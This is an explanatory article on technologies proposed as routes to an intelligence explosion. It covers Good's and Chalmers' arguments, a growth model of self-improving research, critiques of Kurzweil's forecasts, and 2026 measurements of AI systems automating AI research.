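# Technologies proposed as routes to an intelligence explosion, and how far each has advanced

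## What an intelligence explosion is, and the technologies proposed to cause it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which more capable minds or machines design still more capable ones at an increasing rate. In the most familiar version, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that designs machines better than they do, that AI builds a better one, and the machines soon far surpass human ability. Writers have proposed other technologies that might start or contribute to such a process, including embryo selection and editing, implants that connect brains to computers, software copies of brains, factories that build things molecule by molecule, and robots that build robots. Some writers have also promised an end to disease, the reversal of ageing and backups of the brain.

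The word *singularity* is broader than *intelligence explosion*. It refers to the idea that technological change, whatever its cause, will become too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three uses of the word: a loose one for any change too rapid to predict, a very strict one for speed and intelligence that go to infinity, and a moderate one for the intelligence explosion itself.

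### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic statement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

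Good (1962) had already sketched the steps to the starting point. The first was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, a "baby Newton". Its makers would teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced an earlier precursor to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949 on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann held that automata below a critical level of complexity can only produce simpler ones, but that above this level the process can become "explosive", with every generation more complex than the last.

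Chalmers supplied the missing step, which explains why a machine should be able to improve on itself and not merely on human work. If people designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine that people can design. But it designs better than people do, so it can produce a machine beyond that limit, and therefore beyond itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. His argument has three premises: there will be AI of human level; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. All three presuppose that intelligence is one kind of thing that can be compared across very different systems.

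Even if all this is granted, Good's argument shows only that each machine would be more intelligent than the last. Whether that leads to an explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and he specified neither. If the first improvement were 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving every time, intelligence would keep rising forever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

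### The lists of routes

Good wrote about machines only. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, widened the field to four routes:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
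- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people and engineers could build on that. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and no singularity. If the singularity failed to happen, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

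The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) grouped the technologies as "GNR", for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The label "robotics" is misleading, because the section on it is titled "Robotics: Strong AI", and by strong AI Kurzweil meant machines with intelligence at or above the human level. Kurzweil expected genetics to repair the body and prolong life. He expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to produce devices in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information. It would also produce nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which would reverse any ageing that biotechnology had not and extend human intelligence from inside the brain's capillaries.

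Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would have enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, by 2029. He set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to exceed that of all the human brains of 2005 about a billionfold. He repeated the 2029 and 2045 dates in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The sixteen years between them are slow for a predicted intelligence explosion. Vinge had wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event.

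The most systematic list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field that matters. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists his five paths to it: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (software that reproduces a brain's behaviour by copying its internal workings), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

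Bostrom considered some of these routes more promising than others. In the ranking that *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* draws from his book, AI and brain emulation can both lead to full superintelligence, while biological enhancement might reach a weak form of it. Networks and organisations chiefly help the other routes along, and brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to reach it at all. Machines rank highest because, as Bostrom argued in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of any biological cortex, however much enhanced. Smarter people would therefore not keep up with machines, and by doing better computer science they would make machines overtake them sooner. Bostrom still thought this worthwhile if more competent people then managed the transition.

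His case against interfaces was more practical, according to *SRG 4*, another summary from the reading group. Implants carry serious health risks. Eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain well and would be hard to improve on. The brain probably has other bottlenecks, so a faster connection would not make anyone think much faster. People also could not download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

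This directly contradicts Vinge, and the disagreement is about what the brain would still do once it was connected to a computer. One reader of *A Visualization* defended the route by imagining people who hand over more and more of their thinking to the attached computer, until the organic part is a tiny fraction of the whole. That may be possible, but the improvement would then take place in the computer, so the route would have become AI with a person attached.

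Ranking the routes by confidence gives a different order from ranking them by ceiling. Bostrom expected emulation and biological enhancement to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies, whereas the route to AI was less clear to him and might include a sudden jump. Both he and Vinge reasoned that with several routes open, one would probably work. That argument is weaker if the routes depend on one another. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion objected that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. Vinge's own essay supports this objection, because he conceded that three of his four routes depended largely on better computer hardware.

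Another participant replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument, so that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could do the same in turn. The same reasoning applies, which is why biological enhancement belongs on the list. Someone else objected that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computing machine, let alone a greater intelligence. Being better than one's makers at everything they do is not enough if building a greater intelligence is beyond them both.

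### What the technologies would do

Taken together, the lists mix technologies that would act on progress in quite different ways.

AI, brain emulation, embryo selection, gene editing, interfaces and better-organised networks would all raise intelligence, or at least the amount of it available for research. These are the only candidates for an explosion in Good's sense, because they produce the intelligence that designs their next version.

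Molecular assemblers (proposed machines that build objects by placing molecules in chosen positions) and robots that make robots would speed up physical production. If each machine copies itself once a year, one machine becomes two after one year, four after two and eight after three. The doubling time stays at a year unless somebody or something invents a better machine. Production can still contribute to an intelligence explosion by supplying chips, power stations and laboratories.

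Cures for disease, the reversal of ageing and brain backups are results that people hope to get from faster progress, and they need not speed up further progress themselves. Longer lives would add something to research, since experienced scientists could work for longer, but the gain would be limited. If careers doubled from forty years to eighty and as many people entered the profession as before, the number of working scientists would eventually double and then stop growing. A preserved brain in storage adds nothing to research unless somebody can run it.

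Kurzweil proposes nanobots for all three roles: manufacturing, adding to the brain and medicine. Success in one role would not be evidence that they could fill the others.

### When a loop runs away

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment," or how much more capable a mind becomes when it uses its gains in ability to improve itself further. A simple growth equation gives the exact condition for an explosion.

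Let A be the capability of some technology and S the research effort that goes into improving it. With units chosen to keep constants out of the way,

dA/dt = A^φ × S^λ.

The exponent λ is the return to added effort. If ten researchers achieve less than ten times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The exponent φ captures how the level already reached helps or hinders the next advance, and β = 1 − φ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, S grows only as fast as staff and budgets. In a fully automated loop the technology does its own research, so S rises in step with A. Writing A for S gives

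dA/dt = A^(φ+λ).

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(β(r−1)), so each doubling of A multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β(1−r)). That factor is less than 1 if r is above 1, so the loop speeds up, but if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

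Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | β | Successive doubling times (months) | Course of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | infinitely many doublings inside 24 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | the same inside about 41 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | the same inside about 93 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | growth that keeps slowing |
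| 0 | 1 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | added effort has no effect |

The equation no longer applies where it gives infinity. Chalmers and Kurzweil both accepted that real growth rates stay finite, and Chalmers claimed only that physical limits probably lie far above human brains. The important threshold in the table is r = 1, which is analogous to von Neumann's critical complexity. A technology can contribute to its own improvement and still fall below this threshold. In the row for r = 0.5, the technology does all its own research, but its progress still slows down.

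This table helps interpret some well-known claims. Chalmers described a "speed explosion", which he distinguished from the intelligence explosion. In it, computers double in speed every two years until human-level machines take over the design work, and the next doublings take one year, six months and three months. The halving is the same as in the top row, but it comes from assuming that every doubling takes the same two years of work from the designers' point of view. In the equation, that means β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find and any positive return to effort produces a runaway. Vinge's failure scenario, in which design work grows too complex to sustain the hardware trend, rests on the opposite assumption. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single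 tipping point. Taken literally, an exponential is the row for r = 1, where growth can change the world very quickly but is not an explosion.

Nobody has an estimate of r for most of the proposed technologies, but three simpler facts provide much of the information needed to make one. Two of these, the gain per cycle and the cycle time (the time from an improvement to the next one it makes possible), have to be read together. A method that improves its product by 10% every month more than triples it in a year. A method that doubles it once in a human generation of twenty-five years improves it by less than 3% a year. Embryo selection has a cycle of roughly that length if the selected children have to grow up and become scientists before the next round can benefit.

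The remaining question is whether the gain feeds back into the input. An implant that lets a paralysed person type greatly benefits that person, but it restores an ability that implant engineers already have, so the next implant comes no sooner. Often the gain speeds up only part of the cycle. If a twelve-month cycle consists of eight months of design and four months of physical testing that cannot be shortened, even designers of unlimited intelligence could cut it only to four months. The equation for the automated loop leaves such steps out, because in it every input to research grows along with A. Clinical trials, factory construction and the growth of a child are all steps of this kind, and a technology that depends on one of them can advance no faster than that step allows until somebody finds a way round it.

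## The claim that all information technologies improve exponentially

Kurzweil expected genetics, brain scanning and nanotechnology to advance as computers had, because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. This law holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. If he is right, a slow physical step in one feedback loop matters less, because engineers will keep finding ways around such steps at a rate that forecasters can predict from past trends.

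### Two feedback loops

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use their best tools to make better ones, as when they design a chip with software that runs on the previous chip. This gives exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, which speeds up its improvement. The doubling time then shrinks, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

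Kurzweil expected progress with any one method to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method nears its limits. He thought a new method would then start another S-curve, and that the successive curves would add up to continuing exponential growth. He counted Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

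Ray Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, ranked by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dV/dt = cV, which is steady exponential growth, like the automated loop with r = 1. He then added spending on computing, N:

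dV/dt = c × N × V.

The proportional growth rate is now cN, so if spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. All the acceleration in the model comes from spending, and the model doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

### Computing and sequencing costs

Computing has kept improving exponentially, but without the acceleration Kurzweil charted in 2001. His chart that year curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, whereas he describes the 2024 version as a roughly straight line. His book *The Singularity is Nearer* puts the gain in computing per dollar since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, a doubling about every sixteen months. The yearly doubling he had previously reported would have given about 260,000-fold. The book also gives a gain of 1.6 trillion times since 1959, which implies a doubling time of about twenty months before 2005. The recent pace is therefore slightly faster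 than the long-run average.

In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) pointed out that his own data for that year fell two orders of magnitude short. His 2045 singularity assumed that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the figure was about 10^14 in 2023 and doubles every sixteen months, it will reach that level around 2076.

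*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which took account of new types of chip and cloud computing, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. For AI chips, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 21 months. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

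The total supply is growing faster than that. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, and more than half of this growth must come from higher spending. The spending has pushed up some prices. The hourly rent of an Nvidia B200 rose from just under $5 in January 2026 to about $5.50–5.80, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*.

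Evidence from software supports Kurzweil's claim better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, through better algorithms, market forces and better hardware. That is much faster than chips alone have improved, but it measures the price of a fixed level of performance, not how quickly the best performance rises.

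The cost of genome sequencing has fallen even faster than the cost of computing, but much less smoothly. Kurzweil puts the drop at about 99.997% since 2005. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded, put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, under $8,000 in late 2011 and about $500 in 2022. The steep decline began when the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel.

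| Measure | Period | Time for output per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, Kurzweil's 2001 chart | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Computing, Kurzweil's 2001 chart | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Computing, Kurzweil's 2001 chart | around 2000 | 1 year |
| Computing, Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 2005–2023 | 16 months |
| AI chips, average purchase | 2023–2025 | 21 months |
| Genome sequencing | 2001–2007 | 20 months |
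| Genome sequencing | 2007–2011 | 5 months |
| Genome sequencing | 2011–2022 | 33 months |

The switch to parallel sequencing was the kind of change of method that Kurzweil describes, but nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve when it would come or how much it would cut costs. Extending the 2001–2007 trend to 2022 gives a cost of about $14,000 per genome, while extending the 2007–2011 trend gives a hundredth of a cent.

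This is a general weakness of the law. It allows any curve to flatten until a new method arrives but does not predict when one will, so a flat stretch cannot refute it. Flat stretches can last decades. Airliners, for example, still fly at about the speed they reached seventy years ago, when jets were introduced.

### From cheap data to understanding

Kurzweil extended the law beyond computers. In a 2006 article, he counted "our understanding of biology" as information technology and claimed that he could forecast the cost of sequencing DNA or the resolution of brain scans as he forecast the cost of computing. He had written in 2005 that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year, and that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the brain works. For nanotechnology, his 2001 essay relied on the trend that technology was shrinking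 by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension per decade, and he expected nanobots to be viable by 2030.

His best example is the Human Genome Project. He wrote that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many thought the rest would take a century. If output doubled every year from then on, the work would end in the fourteenth year. The project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

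But the genome has a known length, about three billion letters, and reading the last letter is the same kind of work as reading the first. Working out what the letters do is a different task, and cheaper sequencing speeds up only part of it. Drug research grew less productive during decades in which sequencing became thousands of times cheaper. Brain scans became sharper, but 2025 passed without the detailed understanding of the brain that Kurzweil had forecast. Similarly, being able to print features a few nanometres wide on a chip does not show engineers how to give a nanobot a motor, a power supply and a way to navigate through a capillary.

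The feedback is also weaker outside computing. A faster computer helps engineers design the next computer, but cheaper genome sequencing does little to help them design the next sequencing machine. Sequencing has improved mostly because of advances in chemistry, optics and computing, so it can improve quickly without a strong feedback loop of its own.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that understanding the brain gets harder as science advances, because closer study keeps revealing more variation to explain. They called this the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their passage on the brake beside Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century.

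AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. In this argument, the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in neuroscience, and exponential growth in hardware does not cause that.

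In his rebuttal, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. His main answer was that the genome holds the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain's trillions of connections must arise from much simpler rules applied repeatedly. He had also attributed a "scientist's pessimism" to specialists, who he said were so immersed in present difficulties that they forgot how much their tools would improve.

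The genome argument limits how much information the brain's design can contain, but it is little help in estimating how long people will need to understand that design. A very short computer program can behave in ways that take years to analyse. Allen and Greaves have the better case on neuroscience, but the difficulty of understanding the brain did not stop AI. The large AI models of the 2020s came from their third option, building from scratch, and borrowed only loosely from the brain.

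### Research that gets harder

The complexity brake is a claim about one science, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured a similar effect across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each, and found that the number rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from the working paper that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year.

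These figures are a serious problem for Kurzweil's model. If the growth rate were proportional to the resources put in, an 18-fold increase in effort would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. It stayed at about two years. Kurzweil attributes the smooth exponential to technology building on itself, but it depended on companies hiring ever more people.

However, the same figures support the possibility of an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. At 6.8% a year it takes about 43 years, during which chip density doubled about 21 times. Although ideas for better chips became much harder to find, each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If machines could do all the work of improving chips, and the returns stayed that high, the loop would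 speed up.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The estimate describes transistor density during the years when Moore's law held, and returns may be lower near physical limits. Machines would also have to speed up chip factory construction as well as chip design. An r of 5 for chips also does not apply to gene editing or brain implants.

### Signs in the economy

If technology as a whole were accelerating, economic statistics should show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that growth in computing and AI was about to set off ever-faster economic growth. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, ever-cheaper computing accelerates growth across the economy, but if every product still needs a certain amount of labour, energy or material, the slowest-growing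 input limits overall growth.

If a singularity is approaching, productivity growth should accelerate, capital's share of national income should rise towards 100%, and the prices of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate. Futurism reported that only two of the seven indicators in an earlier version of Nordhaus's paper pointed towards a singularity. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), used six tests and again found that the singularity was not near. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, interprets this as not before 2100.

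US productivity growth halved, from 36% between 1990 and 2004 to 18% between 2005 and 2019, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil had forecast that the fourteen years to 2014 would bring twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate, and that the next seven would bring as much again. Official statistics leave out some of the value of free digital services, but they would have to leave out an enormous amount for productivity growth to have accelerated as much as he forecast.

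Nordhaus's tests are stronger evidence against Kurzweil than against Good. Kurzweil claims that progress has been accelerating all along, so past data should show it. Good's explosion begins only once machines can do the designing, so earlier statistics could show no acceleration even if he is right. All of Nordhaus's data also come from before AI began to do a large share of research at the leading AI companies.

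### How the dated predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009 and 2019 that were detailed enough for others to grade. He graded the 2009 predictions himself and counted 102 of 108 (94%) correct, or 127 of 147 (86%) on another count.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions independently. They judged 42% of 172 statements true, 46% false and 12% too vague. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, judged 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded in *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%. He added that even 30% was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

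Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong sent 105 of them to volunteers, and 34 people returned 3,078 grades. Their instructions were to judge only accuracy, however trivial or specific the prediction, and to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many predictions combined several claims, which lowered Kurzweil's score with graders who required every part to be right.

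His predictions were most accurate where cheaper storage and faster networks were nearly enough to make them come true. He expected people to buy most of their music, books and software without a physical object, computers to move away from spinning disks, and constant electronic communication to leave a detailed record of everyone's movements. Such predictions often came true late, and many of the predictions for 2009 that the volunteers graded as wrong in 2012 had come true by 2020.

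His predictions were least accurate where they depended on people adopting new equipment and habits. He expected that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images, projected through displays at the eye, so convincing that a caller might seem to be in the room. He also expected touch to be simulated over the whole body.

Part of the decline between the two lists may come from an error in the assumed doubling time, which compounds over longer forecasts. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months and a forecaster assumes twelve, a ten-year forecast is too high by a factor of about 6, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 32.

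## AI systems that carry out AI research

AI is the only one of the proposed technologies whose feedback loop researchers can already measure. The leading AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, and in 2026 they began to publish figures on how much of the work the models do and how fast the results improve. Researchers can use these figures to test the feedback loop directly, whereas Kurzweil could only extrapolate from a trend.

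### One turn of the loop

Developers make a large language model mainly by pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text) across an enormous collection of writing and code. Further training teaches it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Researchers look for ways to train a better model with the same amount of computation. They code an idea, test it in small training runs, and use what works in the next large model. AI agents, models that run programs and work through long tasks on their own, now help at every step. The finished model can then serve as the agent for the next round.

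Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this loop with two main quantities, algorithmic efficiency and capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and the computation used in training. More capable models then help find the next algorithmic improvement.

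Models also improve because chips get better and companies buy more of them, but these gains arrive more slowly than those from new algorithms. A new algorithm can go into use once it has been tested. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers made 82 recorded improvements in about two years. The cycle is longer for the largest models, whose training runs can last months. A new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and a data centre needs land, electricity and a construction crew. Training computation for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, much faster than chips have improved, so most of that growth must have come from spending.

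Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. If Kaplan is right, most recent progress has come from algorithms, the part of the feedback loop with the shortest cycle. AI agents can work on algorithms without waiting for hardware to be manufactured.

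### How much of the research AI does

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR runs an AI agent on each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

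This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found it was doubling about every 3.6 months. They needed a new set of harder tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's tasks are tidier than most research. They are self-contained, a program can score the answer, and the people who set the benchmark times came to them without any background knowledge of the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 instead estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided:

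| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed slightly more than half the time on real research tasks of two to four hours, a length far short of METR's 27 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do inside a laboratory, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

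Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures show fast growth. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At the March success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months.

The agents' abilities were also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. People still have to do the work the agents fail at, which limits how much the agents can shorten a cycle.

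OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. By September they were getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than the month before. It is harder to show how much more research this use produces.

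Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that the increase makes a large speed-up of research as a whole plausible. He reasoned that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, even instantaneous coding could only double the code produced. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other half of the work is not a strict limit. One reader objected that making code easier to produce may let a team try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with his conclusion.

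A more direct test is to ask agents for a better algorithm. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which METR started six models from an advanced stage of the NanoGPT speedrun and let each spend up to $10,000. Volunteers had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of their work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models gained nothing.

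*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent of this kind to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low ones. The robot is useful, but it soon runs out of apples it can reach. Newer models can do harder work. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

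There is also some evidence about judgement, the part of research that many people expected to stay human longest. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

### Whether progress is accelerating

AI could do a lot of research without speeding up overall progress, for instance if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The most direct evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's training and computing records, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees.

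According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that they worked up to twelve times as fast, because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

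Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on models the public has not seen. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend.

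A change of method can also speed up progress in a way that looks like a self-reinforcing loop. Epoch AI found that some measures of capability began rising faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Another measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Reasoning models cannot easily explain METR's result, however, because they arrived during the slower period that METR used for comparison.

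A second record covers pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict a sample of OpenAI's own code that they did not see in training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct next token, from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

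METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss, the penalty a model receives for poor predictions during training, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate this loss to the size of the training run, would suggest a slowdown.

The factor of seven is so large partly because, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from reasoning and other training done after pretraining, which this measure leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

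The two companies' accelerations may also have different causes. OpenAI attributes its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both could be right, since one company's record covers only pretraining and the other's covers finished models. But if OpenAI is right, an acceleration can come mostly from causes other than the loop.

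### Estimates of the returns to research

A fully automated loop speeds up only if r is above 1. While people still do part of the work, acceleration also depends on how much capability a better algorithm adds and how much research a more capable model adds. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the strengths of these two effects. If the product is above 1, AI progress speeds up even when staff and hardware stop growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

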